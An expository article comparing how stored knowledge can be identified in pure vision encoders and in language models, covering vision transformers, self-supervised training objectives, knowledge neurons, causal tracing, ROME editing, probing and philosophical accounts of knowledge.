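# What counts as stored knowledge in a pure vision model, compared with a language model

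## What is a pure vision model, and what can it hold?

A pure vision model is a neural network that takes no text as input and is trained on images or video alone, or on images with class labels. Examples include self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels to turn a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and image classifiers.

The knowledge stored in such a network is harder to identify than the knowledge stored in a language model. A language model given the words "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris", and anyone can check whether that is right. An image encoder given a photograph of Paris returns a list of, say, 768 numbers. The list is not a statement about France that anyone could check, and there is no obvious way to ask the encoder what the capital is.

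Training can still leave a pure vision model with similar vectors for photographs of the same kind of thing. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a small encoder on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the category labels. They then compared the vector of each new photograph with those of the training photographs and predicted its category from the labels of the closest ones. The prediction was right 78.3% of the time.

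### Weights and representations

The weights of a network are the multipliers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A mid-sized image encoder has about 86 million of them. A representation is the set of numbers that the network computes at some layer for one input. The network computes a new one for each picture.

The word "stored" only makes sense for the weights. If a photograph shows a red car, the model's representation may well include the color, but that information came from the photograph. A photocopier also reproduces the color, although it has no knowledge of cars. Anything the network had before it received the photograph must be in its weights or in the design its builders gave it.

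Researchers still usually measure representations, because a single weight out of 86 million means nothing by itself. They can collect representations for thousands of pictures and check whether these differ according to some property of interest, usually with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the frozen representations). Any conclusion about what the weights store is then an inference, and it is only as strong as the argument that the pixels alone could not have supplied the answer.

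### An image's path through a vision transformer

Most of the encoders in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to accept images with as few changes as possible.

The model cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 image patches. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each image patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the "Base" size. The model adds a position embedding to each vector, a learned vector that marks where in the picture the image patch came from. It also places one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out identical for every picture, corresponds to no part of the picture, and serves to gather information from the other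 vectors.

These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 32 in the "Huge" one. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position takes in a weighted mixture of information from all positions, with the weighting computed from their contents. This is the only way for an image patch showing an ear to affect one showing a tail. The fully connected part is a small two-step network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to what they received:

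$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the 197 vectors after layer $\ell$, MSA for attention, MLP for the fully connected part and LN for a rescaling step. Because of the additions, the final vector at each position is the starting vector plus what each layer contributed. An experimenter can remove or replace one contribution at a time, which helps locate where a piece of knowledge is stored.

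At the top, an output head takes the class token's vector as input. In a classifier, the head turns that vector into one score per class. Without the head, the vector serves as the representation of the whole image.

A convolutional network, the older design, slides small filters across the picture. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small neighbourhood, and the same filter applies everywhere, so the designers have built in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. A vision transformer has very little of this built in. Its position embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout when training starts, so it has to learn from data which image patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this is a disadvantage when data are scarce. Their models scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched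 or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. Two networks can therefore behave alike on spatial layout even though only one of them learned that behaviour in training.

### What the training objectives reward

Training reduces a loss, a formula that measures how badly the network performs a task. Which information is worth keeping depends on the task.

When a network is trained on class labels, the loss is high if it gives the correct class a low probability, so training favors whatever separates the classes on the list. Caron and colleagues complain that such labels often reduce a rich picture to a single concept from a fixed set. If the label is "bicycle", keeping information about the rider, the street or the weather lowers the loss only where it helps the network predict "bicycle".

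A large family of self-supervised methods works by matching two views of one image. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the program makes two altered copies of every picture by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. From a batch of $N$ pictures it gets $2N$ copies, and for each copy the network must pick out the partner from among all the others. For partners $i$ and $j$ the loss is

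$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for copy $i$, sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss tells near matches from far ones. The network does well if it keeps what both copies share and what sets this picture apart from the rest of the batch. It can also cheat. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and colour statistics alone are enough to tell pictures apart, which is why the colour distortion matters so much.

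The loss gives the network a reason to drop whatever the alterations change. Chen and colleagues measured this by adding quarter-turn rotations to the alterations, then training a small classifier to tell which rotation a picture had undergone. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time when it used the encoder's representation, but only 25.6% when it used the output of the projection head, a short extra network between the encoder and the loss. Guessing gives 25%. A researcher who measured only the projection head's output would have concluded that the network had lost the information about orientation. But users discard the projection head after training and keep the encoder, which still carries that information.

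Any matching method also has to rule out a trivial solution in which every picture gets the same vector. SimCLR does it by contrast with the other pictures in the batch. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, do it without such comparisons, using a loss with three ingredients:

$$\ell = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the vectors for the two sets of views. The term $s$ is the average squared distance between partners, $v$ penalizes any dimension that varies too little across the batch, and $c$ penalizes pairs of dimensions that vary together. This pushes the model to use each dimension for a separate difference between pictures.

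DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture. The student also receives small crops and must reproduce the teacher's output. For example, from a crop that shows little more than a wheel, the student has to produce an output close to the one the teacher computed from most of the car. This rewards the student for linking a fragment to the scene it came from.

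The other main approach trains a network to fill in missing parts of an image, which is closer to how language models train. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, MAE, that hides 75% of the image patches, runs the encoder on the remaining 49 out of 196, and has a small second network, the decoder, predict the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. MAE hides so much because images are repetitive, and a network can often fill in a single missing patch from its neighbours without any understanding of objects. In text, even a few missing words are hard to predict, and BERT, a language model trained this way, typically hides 15%. MAE's training rewards learning about local colour and texture, and enough about the layout of objects to make a good guess. With even more of the image hidden, the predictions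 differed from the original but remained plausible. The predicted pixels were not in the input, so the weights must have contributed to them. However, some of those weights were in the decoder, which users discard after training.

Whether a model is trained by matching views or by filling in missing parts affects where in the network the useful information sits. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared vision transformers of the same size trained in these two ways in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* In the view-matching model, attention covered the whole picture and followed the shape of objects, and the later layers mattered most. In the filling-in model, attention stayed local, the model relied on texture, and the early layers mattered more. A finding about where one encoder holds shape may therefore not apply to another with the same design but different training.

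The leading approach for video predicts representations of the hidden parts of a clip instead of their pixels. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) compares the two losses. MAE sums squared differences between predicted and true pixels, while the JEPA family of methods sums absolute differences between predicted and target vectors. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, explain that the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of every leaf on a tree is not, so a pixel loss trains the network on details it can't predict. They trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with a loss that favours motion and other predictable features. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, also applied the loss to the visible parts of the clip, to make the vectors correspond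 more closely to specific places and moments.

### Present encoders, and where the pure case ends

The leading self-supervised image encoder is DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe in *DINOv3*. It has 7 billion weights and combines the two ideas above, matching crops and filling in hidden image patches, though it fills in representations rather than pixels. This combination makes it hard to classify. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) lists DINOv3 and MAE as filling-in methods, but lists DINOv3's predecessor DINO as a matching method. In November, *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) still named DINOv3 as the most recent step in this line of work.

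Encoders like CLIP are language-supervised, so they are not pure vision models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, describes an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text, so that each picture's vector lies close to its caption's vector. If a picture's caption reads "Eiffel Tower, Paris", the loss pushes the image encoder to place the tower near the word "Paris". The image encoder can therefore learn facts that the pixels don't show, which a pure vision model can't do because it trains without captions.

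The definition of a pure vision model is partly a matter of choice. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) reserves the phrase "pure vision encoders" for models such as MAE and DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), which train without captions or class labels. Here, the term also covers classifiers, because a class label reaches the network as a position in a list and never as a word, although people wrote the list. Label-free models are not wholly free of human categories either, since the training data for DINOv3 include ImageNet, whose pictures people gathered category by category. Some current encoders are plainly mixed. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate DINOv3, the caption-trained SigLIP 2 and the segmentation model SAM 3 all at once, so anything it holds may have come indirectly from captions.

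Language-supervised encoders are a useful comparison because they can share the vision transformer design with a pure model. If CLIP holds something that DINOv2 lacks, the captions are the likely reason, but the larger training set could also explain it. In the models that Oneata and colleagues tested, MAE had trained on 1.3 million images, DINOv2 on 142 million and CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs.

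A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, which can then answer questions about a picture in words. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder, which had trained without any text, to a language model, and the pair scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. The encoder's vectors evidently carry a good deal that a language model can use. But a correct answer doesn't show which part stored the knowledge. If such a pair is shown the Eiffel Tower and correctly names the capital of France, the encoder may have only identified the tower, and the rest was already stored in the language model.

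## How are facts found inside a language model?

Researchers have used written questions to search for where a language model stores a fact. The two best-known methods, from 2021 and 2022, both start with a single fact and a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model has the fact, they turn the triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is a fixed list of words and pieces of words. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If "Dublin" gets the highest probability, researchers count the model as having the fact.

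When a model completes a fill-in-the-blank prompt with "Dublin", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, it must have got the word from its weights. This makes such prompts a convenient test of storage. Researchers can also measure how the probability of "Dublin" rises or falls as they change things inside the model.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to trace each fact to a few individual neurons. They studied BERT, which has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons in its fully connected part. Each of these neurons adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output, in proportion to how active the neuron is. They hypothesized that, for each fact, a handful of these vectors push the output towards the right answer.

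To score a neuron, let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when the experimenter forces neuron $i$ in layer $l$ to take the value $v$, and let $\bar w_i^{(l)}$ be the value it takes normally. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar w_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\, \bar w_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

The formula adds up the changes in the probability of "Dublin" as the neuron's value rises from zero to normal. A neuron that makes a large difference gets a high score.

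Some high-scoring neurons respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To remove them, Dai and colleagues used an average of about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

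"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" lists two neurons, in layers 9 and 10, for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Among sentences collected from the web, these neurons were most active for ones that state this fact. They were hardly active for a sentence that calls Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland, although it names the same two places.

Setting the activity of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead zeroed the most active neurons, the probability fell by only 1.5%. They also tried to replace facts by rewriting the vectors of the facts' neurons. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote the vectors of random neurons. So a fact's neurons clearly have some influence on the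 answer, but most attempts to change a fact through them failed.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) damaged a model's information about the subject of a prompt, then looked for the internal values that could restore the correct answer. The procedure runs the model three times. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", where the correct answer is "Seattle".

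1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every internal vector, one for each token at each layer, and notes the probability of "Seattle", written $P[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the model still has the relation but has lost much of the subject. The probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*[o]$.
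3. In the restored run, the experimenter corrupts the subject again but puts back one saved vector $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ and layer $l$. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

The differences between the runs give two measures:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

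The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one vector raises it again. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the important vectors are.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that the model got right. The correct answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, a loss of about 19 percentage points. Restoring a vector at the end of the prompt, in the last layers, recovered much of this loss, which is unsurprising because the model computes its output from there. The new finding was that restoring a vector in the middle layers also helped, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle" in the Space Needle example). At layer 15, this recovered 8.7 points on average, even though several words of the prompt were still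 to come.

They then restored only the contributions of the fully connected parts, or only those of attention. At the subject's last token, the fully connected parts recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers at a time to see this, because restoring any single layer had almost no effect. Even in this first study, the information was spread over a range of layers.

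Some prompts also differ from the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the first word mattered and the second hardly did. In another case, the model seemed to predict that a person played the piano mainly because the prompt contained the word "performing". A model can therefore complete a fill-in-the-blank prompt correctly without recalling the fact.

Tracing only changes representations, though. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME. It treats the second matrix $W$ of a fully connected part as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key, $k_*$) retrieves a vector of information about it (the value, $v_*$). The edit replaces $W$ with

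$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text, and the vector $\Lambda$ takes whatever value makes the new matrix return $v_*$ for $k_*$. This changes the entry for one subject while disturbing the others as little as possible.

Researchers edited 7,500 false facts into a language model, one at a time. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. Tests on similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, came out right 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, so the edit had evidently changed more than the wording of one sentence.

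### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows that the subject's last token is important, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues worked out how the information gets there in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Information can move between positions only through attention, so they blocked parts of it. With a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by ___", they stopped the last position from attending to the subject, or to the other words, over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%. The other words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did.

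The researchers also examined what the subject's vector contains. A language model's final step converts a vector into scores for every token, and researchers can apply the same step to a vector from an earlier layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the early fully connected parts reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

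According to this work, a language model recalls a fact in three steps. In the Space Needle example, the fully connected parts in the early and middle layers first add many associations with the tower to the vector at the end of "Needle". Information about the relation, "is in downtown", then reaches the last position. Finally, attention at the last position extracts the city from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues found that attention delivered the final answer in 68.2% of their GPT-2 queries. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens in the subject's vector, on average.

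Some facts seem to be stored partly in attention layers, not only in the fully connected parts. An attention layer consists of several heads, which are smaller attention units that work in parallel. The same study found that in 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2, the weights of some head already linked the subject to that answer.

### What changed in 2026

Recent work has kept the three-step outline and added detail about its timing. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used activation patching on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion weights. While the model processes a prompt that asks for the capital of France, Agarwal replaces the vector at the last position in one layer with the corresponding vector from a prompt that asks for the language of France. If the output switches to "French", the vector at that layer controls which relation the model applies.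 To test the subject, Agarwal patches in the vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan and checks whether the output switches to "Tokyo".

The relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. Information about the subject was present in the early layers but had not yet reached the end of the prompt. When Agarwal patched the country's own token instead, the answer switched in 90–100% of cases, starting from the earliest layers.

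Individual attention heads carry much of the information about relations. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each. The probes reached up to 91% accuracy when given each head's contribution separately, and up to 87% when given the combined attention output. A probe shows only that the relation can be decoded, and the model may not use that information.

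Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested whether a model uses the information, and also found a limit of describing facts as subject-relation-object triples. The right way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___" depends on the year. It is Real Madrid after "In 2010" and Juventus after "In 2020", so a model has to store several objects for the same subject and relation and choose between them.

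Niwa and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in the year. They found that the year affects the answer in two ways, and that the two effects roughly add up. The subject's tokens attend to the year, so the vector for "Ronaldo" already favours the right club for that year. The last position also attends to the year directly. They then found the heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, and removed what these heads took from the subject. The model then stopped giving the correct answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% when they did the same to random heads that contributed equally.

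A more basic problem is that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to name the venue of Oasis's first gig but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

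Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. When models could work through such steps, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Most models could also pick the right answer from a list as easily for reverse questions as for direct ones. A wrong answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing. The study measured only behaviour, so its results don't show where in the model the unrecalled facts are.

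### Does each fact have its own place?

Critics doubt that these methods find facts at all. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. In BERT it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", just as clearly as it picks out neurons for capitals. Suppressing the first neuron made singular words less likely and plural words more likely. It also changed the probability of words such as "scattered", which can go with either, so even "the singular neuron" would be inaccurate. The edit had little effect on which form BERT chose. BERT still chose the right one in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%.

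ROME did badly on Niu and colleagues' consistency checks. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" and a dentist for "my tooth pain". They conclude that the fully connected layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow which, and that these aren't knowledge.

 

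The synonym failure is more damaging than the reversal failure. Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits work in only one direction, and Calderon and colleagues found that unedited models also struggle with reverse questions. An edit that fails in reverse may therefore have been made in the right place in a model that stores each direction separately. If the edit altered a fact about dentists, it is harder to explain why the change doesn't carry over from "toothache" to "tooth pain".

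Another objection is that where a fact is found depends on how the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons separately for each paraphrase of a fact and checked how many were found for more than one. In LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 77% of facts failed their consistency threshold under all three localisation methods. They propose that for these facts the neurons are associated with the question rather than the fact. Even among the facts that passed, fewer than one in five neurons were found for more than one paraphrase. Dai and colleagues could not have seen this, because their filter discarded the neurons that paraphrases didn't share.

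A successful edit doesn't show where a model stored the original fact. As Geva and colleagues note, Peter Hase and others showed in 2023 that editing can change a fact at places other than where tracing locates it. Writing a new answer into a layer shows that the layer can influence the output, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else.

The evidence supports localising facts to a typical position in the prompt and a rough range of layers, but not to a small, fixed set of neurons for each fact. The traced pattern appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion weights and persisted when the type of noise changed. ROME's edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as tracing had predicted. Agarwal, using a different patching method on different models, also found the subject's information at the subject's token.

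### What the prompt supplies

All of these experiments depend on things that a text prompt provides ready-made. An image encoder's input doesn't provide them in that form, so researchers who want to patch or edit the encoder have to find substitutes.

- A named subject. The words "The Space Needle" pick out one thing in the world, and the experimenter can corrupt exactly those words.
- A relation that can vary alone. Changing "capital" to "language" asks something else about France while France stays the same, which is how Agarwal separated the two signals.
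- An answer from a fixed vocabulary. "Seattle" has a probability in every run, so the experimenter can measure a partial recovery as well as a complete one.
- Known token positions. The experimenter knows where the subject ends and where the answer will appear, and can average over 1,000 different sentences by lining up these points.
- Matched pairs. Two prompts can differ in a single year or country, so any difference between the runs comes from that change.
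- Paraphrases. Several wordings of one fact help to separate the fact from the sentence that expresses it, and they exposed the inconsistency that Chen and colleagues found.

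## Why does a vision model lack subject, relation and object?

The prompt "The capital of France is ___" contains a subject and a relation, and a language model completes it with an object. An image encoder takes a photograph, which has no named subject or relation, and outputs a vector.

A formal definition of knowing a fact makes it clear how much depends on these slots. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take a question $q$, such as "What is the capital of France?", and pair each correct answer $a$ with plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, such as London. A scoring function $S$ uses the language model to rate every answer. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher rating:

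$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\,[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\,]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all wordings of the question gives the model's knowledge of the fact. Nobody can compute this for an unmodified image encoder, because it accepts neither $q$ nor $a$ as input.

### An image shows an instance

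A photograph of a dog shows one dog at one moment. Nothing in the photograph determines whether the subject is this dog, its breed, dogs in general or the lawn the dog is standing on.

Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, discusses the philosopher Fodor's comparison of pictures with sentences. The sentence "Judas is an apostle" divides into a name and a predicate, but a picture can be divided in endless ways, none more correct than another. In Fodor's example, a photograph of three giraffes on a plain also shows a family of giraffes and a piece of land with animals on it. A viewer who has the concept of a giraffe can extract "three giraffes" from the photograph, but a camera needs no such concept to take it.

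Experiments like causal tracing corrupt only the subject, which is hard to do in a photograph because the experimenter first has to decide which image patches make up the subject. The same patches may also show something else in another picture. Balog points out that one part of *The Last Supper* shows Judas's eyes only because of the painting around it. In a different painting, a matching patch might show the markings on a snake.

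A picture can name a subject if it contains writing. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names on photographs that contained no other detectable text. For each word, they took the difference between the encoder's vectors for these pictures and for the same pictures with the lettering scrambled, and averaged it over 96 backgrounds. They then checked which words were close together. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of the countries tested had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates, compared with 1.7% in an untrained network. DINOv3 trains without captions, so the link between country and capital must come from the training images. The three DINOv2 models tested did no better than the untrained network, so most of the encoders in this literature probably can't take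 a written word as a subject.

### Nothing selects a relation

Even for written words, closeness doesn't show how two words are related. In the largest DINOv3 model, the nearest neighbours of "germany" were "berlin", "austria" and "vienna". A word close to "germany" can therefore be its capital, a neighbouring country or that country's capital. But Gjølbye and colleagues found that the step from country to capital points in a similar direction for different countries. A researcher could use this step to find capitals, but would first have to work it out from known country-capital pairs.

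An ordinary photograph contains no words to indicate which fact is wanted. A researcher with a picture of the Eiffel Tower might want to know its city, height or builder, but the picture is the same in each case. A classifier is limited to one question, which of a set of classes the picture belongs to, and its builders fixed that question when they chose the labels. A self-supervised encoder has no such question after training, and it computes the same vector whatever the user wants to find out.

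According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), vision models are harder to interpret than language models partly because they often have no clearly defined task. Studies of language models usually start from a predefined task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Many of the features that vision models learn are also hard to describe in words, and an image has far more patches than a typical test sentence has tokens.

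### The output is a score or a vector

A classifier comes closest to returning an object. For a photograph of a banana, it gives a high score to the position in a list that people have labeled "banana". Researchers can measure changes in this score, as they can with the probability of "Seattle". However, the list contains only the classes its builders chose. If these are all kinds of physical objects, no position stands for "yellow" or "tropical".

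A vision encoder without a classifier returns only a vector, and there is no single correct vector for an image of a banana. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why findings from language models don't transfer easily. A language model takes in and returns separate tokens that people can read, while a vision transformer takes in continuous image patches and returns continuous representations.

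### The picture may contain the answer

A researcher can make up for the missing slots, for example by training a probe to predict the color of the object in a picture. A more serious problem is that the picture usually contains the evidence for the answer. When a probe on an image encoder returns "yellow" for a photograph of a banana, that answer may have come from the photograph, whereas a language model's "Dublin" can't have come from the prompt.

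Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, distinguish seeing yellow pixels in a picture from knowing that bananas are yellow. They point out that Oneata and colleagues tested encoders for knowledge of color with full-color photographs, so those probes may have only detected the color of the pixels. The same doubt applies to any other visible property, such as how many legs an animal has.

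Three tests help to separate stored knowledge from information that the picture supplies.

1. **The information is absent from the input.** "Yellow" fails this test for a color photograph of a banana. It passes for a greyscale version, as long as brightness and texture don't give the color away. Chen and colleagues use greyscale pictures for this reason.
2. **The network acquired the information in training.** An untrained network of similar design provides a simple check. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how many of a printed noun's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category, such as animals or food. The share was 18.1% for the largest DINOv2 model and 18.3% for an untrained network, so DINOv2 fails. The largest DINOv3 model passes, with 30.8%.
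3. **The model uses the information.** A probe can't establish this. The researcher has to change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

A small experiment on counting shows that a probe alone can pick out the wrong layers, which is why the last test is needed. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a plain grid, which it learned to do perfectly. They then copied vectors between its runs on two pictures, one with two shapes and one with a single shape. In the last layers, a probe could read the total from an image patch that showed a shape, with more than 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's vector into the other run didn't change the model's count. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on these patches, yet copying the vector from one of them could change the count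 from one to two, even though the same shape was already in that place.

This was one model with very simple pictures, so it doesn't show how often probes mislead. It also had a classifier on top, which gave Huang and Chang a count to watch. An encoder has no such output, so a researcher running the third test on one has to attach a classifier or choose another measure of change, and the result may depend on that choice.

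### Recognising a dog

The three tests are easy to apply to the color of a banana but harder to apply to recognition. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog the label "dog". It learned to do so in training, and its output depends on what it learned. But it's unclear whether the information was absent from the input.

The information that a picture shows a dog is in one sense already in the picture, since anyone can see the dog. But the pixels don't group the dog with chihuahuas and Great Danes while leaving out foxes. The network had to learn that grouping. The claim "this picture shows a dog" therefore depends on both the picture and the weights, but only the weights store the mapping from appearance to category.

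Human expertise also combines sensory input with an ability to identify it. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) give the example of a wine-taster whose skill enables him to know that he is drinking a Bordeaux. He gets the taste from the glass but already has the ability to identify it. Whether a network's ability to identify a dog counts as stored knowledge depends on the definition of knowledge, about which researchers and philosophers disagree.

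### Rival views of what counts as knowledge

One definition counts as knowledge whatever can be decoded from a model. Gekhman and colleagues distinguish the knowledge a language model expresses from the knowledge it encodes "internally". To measure the latter, they train a linear probe on the model's representations to predict whether an answer is correct. Across three models, the probe ranked answers better than the models' own probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so a test of outputs alone would have missed this knowledge.

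This view suits image encoders well, because their users train classifiers on the vectors anyway. But it counts too much as knowledge. A probe can decode "yellow" from the raw pixels of a color photograph, and nobody would say that the pixels store knowledge about bananas. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also warns that it is not obvious what one can infer from a probe's success. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it.

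*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that a pattern of activity inside a system represents something only if the system uses the information in that pattern to perform a task. This rules out the unused counts in the last layers of Huang and Chang's model. However, every claim about what a system represents then applies to only one task, and the paper objects that this makes such claims less general. The objection is especially serious for image encoders, because users choose the task after training. An encoder might represent color when a farmer uses it to sort fruit by ripeness, but not when the farmer uses it to count fruit.

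*Visual General Intelligence* (2026), a white paper, describes visual intelligence as the capacity to acquire usable knowledge from visual experience. A system with such knowledge can predict what may happen next and reconstruct what it doesn't directly observe. Recognising a fully visible face and filling in the hidden half of a face both come from training, so it seems too strict to count only the second as knowledge because it goes beyond the input. The white paper's account is broader than that, because it also includes applying what a system has learned to new visual tasks.

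The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the distinction between skill and belief to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. One of his arguments was that skill comes in degrees, while a person either knows a fact or doesn't. A common example of the distinction is a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery but still got better over ten trials at tracing a star seen in a mirror. Critics reply that H.M. needed to hear the instructions again before each trial, so the skill still depended on facts.

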